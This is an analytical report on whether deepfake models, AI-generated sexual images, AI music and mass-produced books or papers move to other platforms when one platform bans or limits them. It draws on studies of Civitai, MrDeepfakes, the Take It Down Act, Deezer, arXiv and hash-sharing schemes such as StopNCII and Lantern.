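| Civitai | 10,678 | None disclosed |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 (100%) |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 (23%) |
| Shakker | 1,015 | None disclosed |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 (93%) |
| Tensor.Art | 781 | 305 (39%) |
| Hugging Face | 621 | None disclosed |
| ModelScope | 20 | None disclosed |

CivArchive exists to list files from other sites, so all its listings are mirrors. Without it, the share of mirrors falls to 1,442 of 15,629 listings, or about 9%. The true share is probably higher, because uploaders may not disclose that they are re-posting someone else's model.

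The study's summary also describes 11.99% of the models as still accessible after a ban. That percentage covers only CivArchive, where 997 of the 8,318 listings were for models that had disappeared from Civitai. Those 997 are 4.2% of all 23,947 listings in the study. Uploaders may have deleted some of these models themselves, so not all were necessarily banned.

### Did developers move to the archive?

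Wang and colleagues describe a "sudden mass migration" from Civitai to CivArchive. More of the listings they found date from April 2025 than from any other month. CivArchive had 62% of that month's listings, and 79% of those were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Civitai's 451 new listings made up at most 38% of the month's total, so CivArchive had at least about 580 listings dated 24 April.

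The timing suggests a link to Civitai's new rules, but not that developers moved. A date on CivArchive probably records when the archive added a listing, so the same jump would appear if its operators had imported a large batch or rebuilt their catalogue that day. Civitai's new rules may well have prompted such an import, but that would be a reaction by the archive's operators rather than by developers.

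Most of the models also stayed on Civitai. Of the archive's 8,318 listings, 5,680 include a Civitai download link. Some of those links may be dead, but only 997 of the listed models had disappeared from Civitai. For the rest, the archive offered another way to find a model still on the original hub.

New uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but these totals are weak evidence about whether the developers most affected by the ban left. Most of the models were adult content that Civitai still allowed, so their makers had no reason to leave. The researchers also apparently counted only listings that were still online when they searched, up to May 2026, so both totals would omit models of real people that Civitai had deleted.

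Four developers tried to stop other people from copying their models by adding long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases help the developers find unauthorised copies and may lead stricter hubs to remove those copies automatically.

Others promote their models on several hubs at once. The researchers found 2,093 listings that linked to the same model elsewhere. They also traced 668 listings across three sites to what looks like one business that makes models to order and advertises 914 completed commissions. If one hub bans such a seller's models, customers can still find the seller through the others.

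### What the counts leave out

The study found only 935 listings for models of real people on all eight sites, compared with about 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The number of openly advertised models probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a celebrity tag, whereas Wang and colleagues used keyword searches, which miss copies whose uploaders hide what they are.

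The study's download figures also can't measure total use. Listings average 23,023 downloads on CivArchive and 1,549 on Civitai. Multiplying each average by the number of listings would give CivArchive about 90% of all downloads in the study, which is hard to believe because the site mostly links to files on other sites. CivArchive may have copied download counts from the original hubs, in which case adding the sites' totals would count many downloads twice.

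Downloads are also a poor guide to how many images people make, because one person may download a model and never open it while another makes thousands of images with it. Some users never download a model and instead run it online through a company's service. Two such companies offered 3,930 of the models in the study. Reliable figures would have to come from those companies and from surveys of victims.

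### What Hugging Face did

In July 2025, Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copied models. About a week later, the news site Transformer sent it a list of models, including one for making sexual images in which an actress looks like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some of them but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It also didn't close the accounts of the people who had uploaded the most. A spokesperson asked the public to report content that broke the rules.

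Relying on reports works badly when people can't tell what a file is. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files behind CivArchive listings to 942 collections on Hugging Face. About 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one, and only 12% had Hugging Face's label for adult material, so someone who came across one of these files would often have no reason to report it.

However, only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, and about a third of the collections held more than 100 model files each, so Hugging Face could review a few hundred accounts instead of waiting for thousands of separate complaints. If Hugging Face removed the files, the archive would still have its links to other hosts, but a quarter of its listings in the study had at least one copy on Hugging Face.

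Hugging Face changed its terms after the warning from eSafety, the Australian regulator, but that does not seem to have solved the problem. The change concerns child abuse material, so Hugging Face could enforce it perfectly and still host a model of an adult actress. Neither eSafety nor Hugging Face has published figures on how many models the company has removed under the new terms. The researchers' count runs to May 2026, but they have no matching count from before the change.

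### Licence terms that disappear

A model can stay online but lose the restrictions in its licence. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to harass people or exploit children, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to impose the same conditions on the next user. If an uploader labels a modified version with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, the next developer may never learn of those conditions.

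Jewitt, Li and colleagues studied 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the developer dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. The loss of restrictive terms was greater in their 2026 study, which followed longer chains starting with the dataset.

Much of this looks like carelessness. The 2025 study also presents a tool that compares almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool would let developers who had copied the wrong label fix it in minutes, though it would be of no use to anyone trying to launder a licence.

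Large companies can also make licence terms unclear. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built on Meta's Llama and labelled it with the MIT licence. Further down the page, DeepSeek noted that the original came under Meta's own licence, which requires, among other things, that the names of such models begin with "Llama". The name DeepSeek chose began with "DeepSeek" instead. A developer who read only the label would have missed both the naming rule and Meta's list of prohibited uses.

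The wrong label does not cancel the original terms, but it can make them harder to enforce. If copyright protects a model, its owner can act against anyone who copies it without permission, whatever the label. If the owner has only a contract, it may not bind someone who never agreed to it. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

### Training on another model's output

The same gap between copyright and contract allows people to launder a model's output. Many AI companies forbid customers to use their chatbots' answers to train a competing model. Suppose a company wants to get around that ban:

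1. A research group pays for a chatbot, collects a million answers and trains its own model on them, in breach of the chatbot's terms.
2. The group publishes its model under the MIT licence.
3. The company downloads the group's model, generates a million answers of its own and trains a commercial product on them.

The company never accepted the chatbot's terms, so it has probably broken no contract. Copyright is unlikely to help the chatbot's maker, because many countries do not protect machine-written text, and many chatbot companies give their customers whatever rights exist in the answers. The maker could sue the research group. It would also have a case against the company if the company had arranged the scheme, since courts can hold someone liable for knowingly getting another person to break a contract.

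Laundering works better for chatbot answers than it did for the pirated books in Books3. A ban on training with a chatbot's answers binds only the customer who agreed to it, not others who later obtain the text, whereas relabeling the books could not remove their authors' copyright.

Some licences try to close this gap. The early Stable Diffusion licence, for example, also covers any model trained on Stable Diffusion's images to perform similarly. But someone who finds those images on the web and trains on them has not necessarily agreed to the licence either.

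Meta loosened its rules in July 2024. Its earlier Llama licences banned using Llama's output to improve other language models. Developers may now do this as long as the new model's name begins with "Llama", so they have less reason to disguise where their training data came from.

How often companies launder output is unknown. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek publishes its R1 model under the MIT licence and explicitly allows people to train other models on its output. If OpenAI is right, thousands of developers who have since trained models this way may have benefited indirectly from answers that OpenAI's terms were meant to protect. DeepSeek later denied copying the answers deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so its model could have learned from them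 without anyone at DeepSeek breaking OpenAI's terms.

At least one company has retrained a model to avoid a possible conflict with another company's terms. In 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly, a language model trained on answers from an OpenAI model. Customers asked whether they could use it commercially, and OpenAI's terms made that doubtful. More than 5,000 Databricks employees then wrote about 15,000 replacement questions and answers, which the company used to train a second version that anyone could use commercially.

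## What happens to generated content when one outlet closes or tightens?

After a large website for fake sexual videos closed in May 2025, posting on other sites rose by more than its former users could account for. Researchers have studied displacement more carefully for these images than for other AI-made content. Music services, booksellers and preprint servers mostly publish how much they receive or remove, which isn't enough to tell whether content moved elsewhere.

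### A law and a shutdown one week apart

MrDeepfakes was a website where people posted fake pornographic videos, mostly of famous women, and paid others to make them. It opened in 2018 as a result of Reddit banning its own deepfakes section a week earlier. The site closed on 5 May 2025. Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes its home page notice, which blamed the loss of data and a "critical service provider".

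A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. President Trump had promised to sign it and did so on 19 May. The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had another year to set up a removal process. Nobody has confirmed that the provider dropped MrDeepfakes because of the Act.

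Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They withheld two of the names to avoid sending visitors there:

- Site A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known people.
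- Site B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own posts, with tags that include "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- 4chan, whose users are anonymous, has an Adult Requests board where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

### How a synthetic control works

To allow for background growth, the researchers built a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock. For each section that hosts fakes, they took these steps:

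1. They counted weekly posts there and in other sections of the same site, which hold ordinary pornography.
2. They found the weighted average of the other sections that best matched the fakes section before 28 April.
3. They kept the same weights after 28 April, which gave an expected number of posts for each week.
4. They subtracted the expected number from the actual one to get a weekly gap.
5. They repeated the exercise for each ordinary section, pretending that the law had targeted it.

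Suppose a mix of 60% of the posts in one ordinary section and 40% of those in another closely matches the number of posts in the fakes section all winter. If the mix predicts 1,000 posts for a week in June and users make 1,700 in the fakes section, the gap is 700.

The last step is a placebo test. The researchers measured how much worse the prediction for each section became after 28 April and ranked the sections by the size of the change. If the fakes section comes first out of 50, chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten sections, coming first is weaker evidence, because each section would do so one time in ten if nothing had happened.

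| Section | Counted each week | Average gap | Rank in placebo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
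| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. The gaps are large on Site A and 4chan. Site A's gap of 737 posts is about half the section's weekly average over the study, and 4chan's gap of 3,294 is about a third of its weekly average. On Site B, the gap for "AI-generated" posts is closer to a tenth.

On Site B, the changes for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were no larger than chance could produce. The "Fakes" result matters because that tag is for pictures altered to look like someone else, which is closest to what the Act bans. The "AI-generated" tag presumably also covers pictures of invented people, which the Act does not ban. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users may have changed their tags instead of their behaviour, for example by avoiding the word "Fakes". If so, some of the rise in "AI-generated"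 posts is relabelling.

### Did the users of MrDeepfakes move?

Some MrDeepfakes users probably moved to these sites, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Over about seven years, 1,880 people posted 48,734 times on MrDeepfakes, an average of roughly 134 posts a week. Site A alone gained 737 a week. If all of those posts had come from MrDeepfakes, the displacement rate would be about 5.5 even before counting the other two sites. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average when it closed, but it would have needed more than five times its average weekly posts to account for Site A's increase. Site A also gained about 2,500 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes.

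The timing also points to other causes. Posting on Site A began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Moving the starting date back to 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act, hardly changed the average gap but made the break much sharper. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, and acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

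Better tools are another possible cause. The Chinese company Alibaba released the first of its open-weight Wan 2.1 video models in late February 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compared ten families of downloadable video models that October and found that Wan accounted for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai that could be linked to one of them. A better video generator would increase posts in a section for fakes and do little for ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control would wrongly include that increase in the law's effect. Demand was also growing before 2025. America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

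The 4chan result is the weakest of the large ones. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the House vote. Synthetic controls assume that nothing else disrupts the comparison boards at the same time, but the outage disrupted all of them. The requests board may have recovered faster than the others. The analysis also had only nine usable comparison boards.

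The requests there also make migration from MrDeepfakes less likely. The researchers read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts, and 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image. Most targets seemed to be private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, whereas MrDeepfakes dealt mainly in celebrities.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that legal pressure mainly moved activity between sites. Their data more strongly support the narrower claim that the vote and the closure did not push posting on these three sites below the expected level. They counted posts, not views, so they cannot tell whether people who only watched videos on MrDeepfakes found them elsewhere or lost interest. They also could not see private chat groups.

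The pattern resembles what happened in 2018, when two large American websites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Researchers later found that advertisements and visits rose within months on foreign sites outside the reach of American law.

Fake-related posting rose most on Site A, which appears to ignore removal requests and whose domain and hosting records point to Belize. Site B, by contrast, publishes a list of more than 700 websites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host. Three sites are too few to establish that leniency attracted the extra posts, but the difference is consistent with people choosing sites for their looser rules.

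### How forum users responded to the law

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a different part of 4chan, a long-running thread on its general board, along with six Reddit forums for AI pornography. They collected about 282,000 4chan comments and 78,000 Reddit posts and comments from 9 June to 21 November 2025, and labelled the 4chan comments automatically.

Users knew about the Take It Down Act and mostly dismissed it. When one asked whether anyone had been arrested, another replied that people still posted celebrity deepfakes on many platforms every day. A few users changed where they shared. One long-standing member wrote that they "share in Session groups since that isn't technically covered in the law". Session is an encrypted messaging app that people can join without giving personal details. Another member told newcomers that, because he was American,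 a skilled model-maker distributed his work only through torrents, which send files directly between users' computers.

These comments are direct evidence that the law moved some sharing out of public view, but not of how much. Only 547 of the 282,000 comments mention Session, and nobody outside its groups can count what members share there.

Medeiros and colleagues also saw mentions of models and other tools rise briefly in July and August, and suggest that Civitai's ban on models of real people had pushed sharing onto 4chan. Their data begin more than two weeks after the ban, so they cannot tell whether it increased sharing on 4chan.

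Their data also show that requests are a poor measure of how many fakes people make. In the thread they studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply, although the software probably missed some. If replies are as rare on the Adult Requests board, its extra 3,294 posts a week may have produced few extra images there. But some frustrated users learn to make their own. Of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had already received help from more experienced members. People who can make fakes on a home computer no longer need a website to supply them, so closing a site has less effect.

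On Reddit, the most-mentioned nudify app lost much of its publicity after it changed its terms. It had rewarded users with free credits for recruiting others, and two-thirds of the posts that mentioned any nudify app contained a referral link. In October 2025 the company gave itself the right to cancel rewards and credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to rival apps. The researchers counted advertising, so the fall may overstate how many customers the app lost.

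### Enforcement since May 2026

Both studies ended before platforms had to remove anything under the Act. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people request the removal of an intimate image shared without consent, then delete it and any known identical copies within 48 hours, according to the FTC (2026). The agency sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, but not to 4chan.

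The 48-hour removal rule is poorly suited to 4chan in any case. Most posts there disappear within days, so an image may be gone before its subject learns of it, and a user can post it again in a new thread. The rule is more useful on sites that keep images for years, but even there it covers only identical copies, and someone with the right model can generate a different picture of the same person in minutes.

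FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, with possible penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The letters are not findings of guilt, since the FTC's template says only that it has "reason to believe" the companies were breaking the law. The FTC objected that the companies offered no way to request removal, so a nudify service could comply by adding a request form to its website and continue making images. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report a platform that misses the removal deadline. Those reports could eventually show which platforms ignore the rule, but they would not show where images go when a platform complies.

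In June 2026 American officials used the criminal part of the Act to seize the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first such seizure under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The victims included heads of state, athletes and journalists. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The Americans could take the domains without help from the country where the operator lived because an American company runs the registry for all .com addresses.

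French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, which had 200,000 accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Researchers could compare those views with changes in traffic to similar sites, which makes CFake a better case for measuring displacement than MrDeepfakes. If the similar sites gained 1 million more views a month than expected, the displacement rate for viewing would be 0.25. No one appears to have published this comparison.

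Seizing a domain redirects the web address but does not delete the files, so an operator who keeps a copy can reopen the site under another name. Arresting the operator makes that harder. American and French officials also did both in October 2026, when they seized the two domains of NudeLeaksTeens and arrested the man they suspect of running it, according to the Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). That site sold stolen images rather than generated ones. MrDeepfakes closed without an arrest or a seizure, so the 2025 results may be a poor guide to what happens after these operations.

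### Music services

Musicians rarely upload songs directly to streaming services. They pay a distributor, such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which sends each track to dozens of services at once, often for a flat yearly fee. Someone who expects one service to reject or label an AI-made track has little reason to move it, because the distributor has already sent it to the others.

The displacement rate is misleading for tracks that are already on many services. If one service deletes 1,000 tracks that are also on 20 others, the number on those services does not rise. The displacement rate is therefore 0 and the net reduction appears to be 1,000, even though listeners can still find every track. Counting plays would be a better measure, because listeners and fraudsters can move to other services even when the tracks do not.

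Deezer, a French streaming service, has the most detailed figures on generated music. It labels albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations. In January 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 such tracks a day, a tenth of its new music. A year later it reported more than 60,000 a day, or about 39%. Distributors send most of the same tracks to Deezer's competitors, so the increase reflects how easily people can generate songs more than it reflects Deezer's rules. The labels, introduced in mid-2025, did not noticeably slow the arrivals.

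Few people choose to listen to these tracks. Deezer said in 2025 that they accounted for about 0.5% of plays. It judged that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent that year, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads songs, uses automated accounts to play them and collects the royalties. Deezer excludes fake plays when calculating royalties.

American prosecutors described how this works when they charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, in September 2024. According to the indictment, he once calculated that his automated accounts could play his songs 661,440 times a day, which at half a cent a play would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Billions of plays of one song would have looked suspicious, so he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and spread the plays across them and across several services, including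 Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music.

Someone running such a scheme can respond to Deezer's rule by moving the automated plays to another service that already has the same songs. This displacement would show up in fake plays rather than uploads. To measure it, several services would have to publish monthly fraud rates for AI-made tracks, using the same definition. Deezer's 85% covers only its own plays, so it shows how common fraud is there but can't show whether fraudsters left.

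Spotify allows AI-generated music but removes spam and songs that imitate an artist's voice without permission. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. That total includes spam that people made without AI, such as duplicates and very short tracks. Since 2024 Spotify has also charged labels and distributors a fee for each track with flagrant fake plays. The fee gives a distributor a reason to turn away a customer whose tracks get fake plays, which would keep that customer's songs off every service the distributor supplies. The customer could still sign up with another distributor.

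Bandcamp, where musicians upload and sell their work directly to fans, went further in January 2026. It banned music made wholly or largely by AI and asks users to report suspected tracks. Someone banned from Bandcamp can still pay a distributor to put the same music on streaming services, and may have done so already. The ban can keep Bandcamp's shop as its customers want it, which may be all the company intended, but it probably has little effect on how much generated music exists.

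### Amazon's limit on new books

In September 2023 Amazon limited authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. It had recently begun requiring them to disclose AI-generated text and images to the company, though it does not share this information with readers. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in new titles and expected the limit to affect very few people.

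Amazon's limit of three new books a day still lets one account publish 1,095 a year, far more than any human could write. It stops only mass uploads, and someone willing to break Amazon's rules could spread those across several accounts. Amazon does not publish how many new titles it receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit reduced that number. Counts of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, would miss some titles because Amazon lets authors publish e-books without one.

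Authors can sell through other shops, and distributors such as Draft2Digital will send one file to several of them. But many authors have a reason to stay with Amazon, because they can earn money from Kindle Unlimited, its subscription library, only if they sell the e-book nowhere else. Someone who generates books to collect these payments would lose them by selling the same books elsewhere. Displacement is therefore probably lower for these books than for songs, but nobody has measured it.

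### arXiv's cap on papers

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose to 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

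This was a rise of 4.4%. Doubling in two years means growth of about 2.9% a month, which would have produced about 41,500 submissions in October without the cap. The actual total was some 600 higher, so the cap did not visibly slow growth. But one month is a short test, and October is usually busy for arXiv. A cap could also block many papers without bringing the total down. If 500 people would each have submitted five papers, it would stop 1,500 of them, which is less than 4% of the total and could easily be hidden by a busy month.

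Most scientists submit fewer than three papers a month, so arXiv's submission cap does not affect them. Those it does affect may not need another server. Four authors in a research group could take turns submitting, which would spread their papers across more arXiv accounts without changing the total.

Authors could also turn to other servers, such as SSRN, Preprints.org or Zenodo. One way to detect this would be to compare submissions there before and after October in the fields that arXiv covers, allowing for the growth that AI is probably causing everywhere. A better way would be to track where people who had regularly submitted more than two papers a month posted their later papers. No such count appears to have been published by early December. Many authors would be reluctant to move because their colleagues in physics, mathematics and computer science look for new work on arXiv.

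The share of papers that moderators reject or delay may be a better measure of this cap than total submissions. Moderators check submissions before arXiv posts them, and a few people who send dozens of papers a month can take up time that others need. If the cap makes those people choose their best two, moderators can spread their attention more fairly even as submissions grow.

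## Has cooperation between platforms or between regulators reduced displacement?

When companies and regulators share information, they can recognise some of what moves from one venue to another. There is much less evidence that sharing reduces the total amount that moves, because the organisations running sharing schemes mostly count what they share and remove, and rarely count what turns up elsewhere.

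### How platforms recognise the same picture

A platform that removes a picture can turn it into a hash, a string of digits that identifies the picture, and share the hash with other platforms. They compare it with the hashes of new uploads without needing to see the original picture.

With a cryptographic hash, any small change to the picture produces a completely different fingerprint, as *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains. Saving the picture again at lower quality is enough. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after small edits. According to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ make them by dividing a picture into squares, converting it to black and white and measuring the shading. To compare two pictures, a platform calculates:

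Difference = digits that differ ÷ total digits

A PDQ hash has 256 binary digits. If a platform counts two pictures as a match when their hashes differ in no more than 31 digits (about 12%), it would catch a compressed copy that differs in 10 digits but miss a heavily cropped copy that differs in 60. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. Raising the limit to 60 would catch the cropped copy but also flag more innocent pictures. People can also alter a picture deliberately until its hash no longer matches.

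If someone generates a second fake of the same woman in a different pose, the result is a new image, not an edited copy of the first. The shading is different, so the hash of the first fake does not help detect the second.

### StopNCII and the Internet Watch Foundation

StopNCII is a tool run by the British charity SWGfL for adults who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures. It makes a hash of each picture on the person's own phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device, and participating platforms look for matches. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that the number of registered images had risen 97% in a year, that the tool had supported more than 785,000 cases, and that Bluesky had joined. These figures don't measure how many uploads platforms blocked.

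StopNCII works best for a photograph that the victim already has. The victim of a fake must find the image before she can use the tool, and she may never see one that a colleague shares in a private chat group. The tool also depends on platforms choosing to take part. A forum that ignores removal requests, as Site A in the MrDeepfakes study appears to, has little reason to join.

Ofcom is trying to get more platforms to use hash matching, which its *Statement* (2026), published in May, recommends for certain services. The measures took effect on 30 September, after which formal enforcement could begin, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non consensual intimate images*. Two months is too short to judge whether the measures have reduced the sharing of known pictures or moved it to sites that ignore British law.

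The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, has a list of more than 3 million hashes. In April 2025 it let small British companies use the list for free, according to the IWF's *Highlights of the year*. This could reduce displacement, because people blocked by a large platform can otherwise move to a small one that cannot afford its own detection system.

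### Lantern

People who move between platforms also take their usernames and contacts with them. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, a programme that lets companies share such clues about child sexual abuse:

1. A company finds abuse on its own service and acts against it.
2. It uploads a signal, such as a username, web address, hash or prompt, to a database that Meta hosts.
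3. Other members check whether the signal matches anything on their services.
4. Each member decides under its own rules whether to act. Lantern does not remove anything automatically.

In one case, Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be coercing girls into making abuse material, and shared details through Lantern, including Discord usernames. Roblox used those details to find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned. Platforms can use Lantern to catch people who come back under another name.

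By the end of 2025 the programme had 31 members, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Members shared 983,602 signals that year and reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, in addition to what the company that shared the signal had removed. The true totals may be higher, because reporting is voluntary.

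In 2025, action against accounts fell by 69% and action against web addresses by 80%, from the 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses listed in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Only the number of pieces of content rose, from 7,048. The Tech Coalition says that yearly changes partly reflect how companies track their results, and that some signals concern old activity that members have already dealt with. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether less abuse is moving between platforms.

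AI-related signals in Lantern rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. Social media companies shared all of them, and all were links, most commonly to nudify services. A social network that receives such a link can remove posts that advertise the service, but the service stays online unless its suppliers act. Cloudflare, on which many nudify sites depend, had joined Lantern but was not yet contributing regularly. Even if Cloudflare used every signal, Lantern would not cover services that make fakes only of adults.

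BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that laws might pressure companies to act on every signal they receive. Some companies might then limit their participation, and others might act on signals automatically. If one company wrongly accused someone, automatic action could lead several others to close that person's accounts too.

### Could hubs share a list of removed models?

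A model file is easier to match than a picture because people who copy a model usually have no reason to change the file. A cryptographic hash can therefore identify the copy whatever its name. The copied Civitai models had uninformative names that hid them from people browsing Hugging Face, but if Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could have searched for exact copies automatically. Keyword searches are much less precise. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on the two hubs in May 2026 by searching for terms that makers of abusive images often use, but some of these terms, such as "realistic" and "girl", also describe many harmless models.

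Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, has a shared list of hashes of models optimised for making child abuse imagery. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) report in *Safety by Design* that the image-generation service Invoke blocks any model on the list but had found no matches by April 2025. That could mean that the list is short or that people with such models avoid services that check. Invoke also cannot see how people use the version of its software that they run themselves.

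Civitai says its internal list had blocked 380 attempts to upload models of this kind and led it to remove 258 already on the site. These counts are rough, because Thorn (2025) reports more than 400 blocked attempts for October 2024, and a running total should not fall. Civitai joined Thorn's child-safety initiative, but Hugging Face did not.

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. Hubs could do this for models of real people without first agreeing on a rule, because by Wang and colleagues' reading all seven hubs with published policies already prohibit or restrict such models. But only one of the seven restricts models for making horror pictures, so a shared list of everything that any hub removes would impose the strictest hub's rules on the others. The list could also spread the effects of pressure from payment firms. A hub that no card company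 had contacted might delete harmless fan-art models just because Civitai had listed them.

Some hubs also benefit when others remove models. Wang and colleagues write that SeaArt and CivArchive began as ways to preserve models that Civitai and others had removed. Such sites would probably ignore a list of removed models, or use it to decide what to save. Hugging Face's participation would still matter, because it stores many of the files that CivArchive links to.

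Uploaders would adapt too. Changing one of the millions of numbers in a model file gives the file a new cryptographic hash, but the pictures the model makes look the same. Hubs could respond by measuring how similar the numbers in two files are, much as perceptual hashing does for pictures. This would take more computing, and it might not recognise a model retrained from scratch on the same photographs.

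### Joint statements and joint enforcement

Regulators in Australia, Britain, Fiji and Ireland founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2022, and others have since joined. Members exchange information and publish common positions, but the network cannot fine companies or give them orders. Each member enforces a law that protects its own public, so Ofcom can pass information to eSafety about a British nudify company but cannot fine the company for failing to protect Australian children.

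Similarly, twelve privacy authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, published a joint statement in August 2023 telling social media companies to protect users' public posts from scraping, the automated copying that is also used to collect AI training data. The statement set out the authorities' shared expectations but created no new power to punish anyone.

Britain and Australia began a joint investigation of the face-search company Clearview AI in 2020. They pooled their evidence, then made separate decisions under their own laws. Australia ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' faces and delete those it had, and Britain fined it. Sharing the work avoided some duplication but gave neither regulator more power over a company in New York.

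The EU's attempt to coordinate its authorities on ChatGPT produced even less enforcement. The European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce in April 2023. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, its May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views", and investigations were continuing. The taskforce issued no joint decision. The Board's power to overrule a lead authority did not help, because it applies only when there is a draft decision to dispute, and OpenAI had no lead authority until February 2024.

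The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the taskforce and the national investigations with helping to push OpenAI to open a European office and publish a privacy policy for Europe. If that is right, the cooperation also indirectly contributed to Italy later losing its fine against OpenAI, which happened because of the new office.

Police forces achieved more against the fake-nudes site CFake. Italy, the United States and France did not need a common regulator because each controlled something the site depended on or had information the others needed.

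### Child abuse imagery

Nearly every country bans sexual images of children, and national hotlines routinely pass reports to one another. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) puts its network at 57 hotlines in 52 countries. If cooperation can prevent displacement, the effect should be visible for this material.

The IWF's *UK-hosted child sexual abuse* reports that Britain hosted 18% of known child sexual abuse material in 1996, when the charity began, and 0.1% in 2020. In 2025 its share was 0.3%, or 951 of 310,437 web pages (IWF's *Geographic Insights*). British hosting companies remove more than 88% of pages within 24 hours of a notice. The IWF's *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018) credits industry self-regulation for the decline, but criminal law also gave companies a strong reason to cooperate.

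A country's share can fall without any material leaving it. If Britain had 18 of 100 pages and kept all 18 while the world total grew to 18,000, its share would drop from 18% to 0.1%. By the IWF's 25th year, its analysts were finding fifteen times as much child sexual abuse material as a decade earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *IWF analysts finding fifteen times more child sexual abuse content online*. Some of that increase came from better searching, because since 2014 the analysts have looked for material themselves as well as relying on reports.

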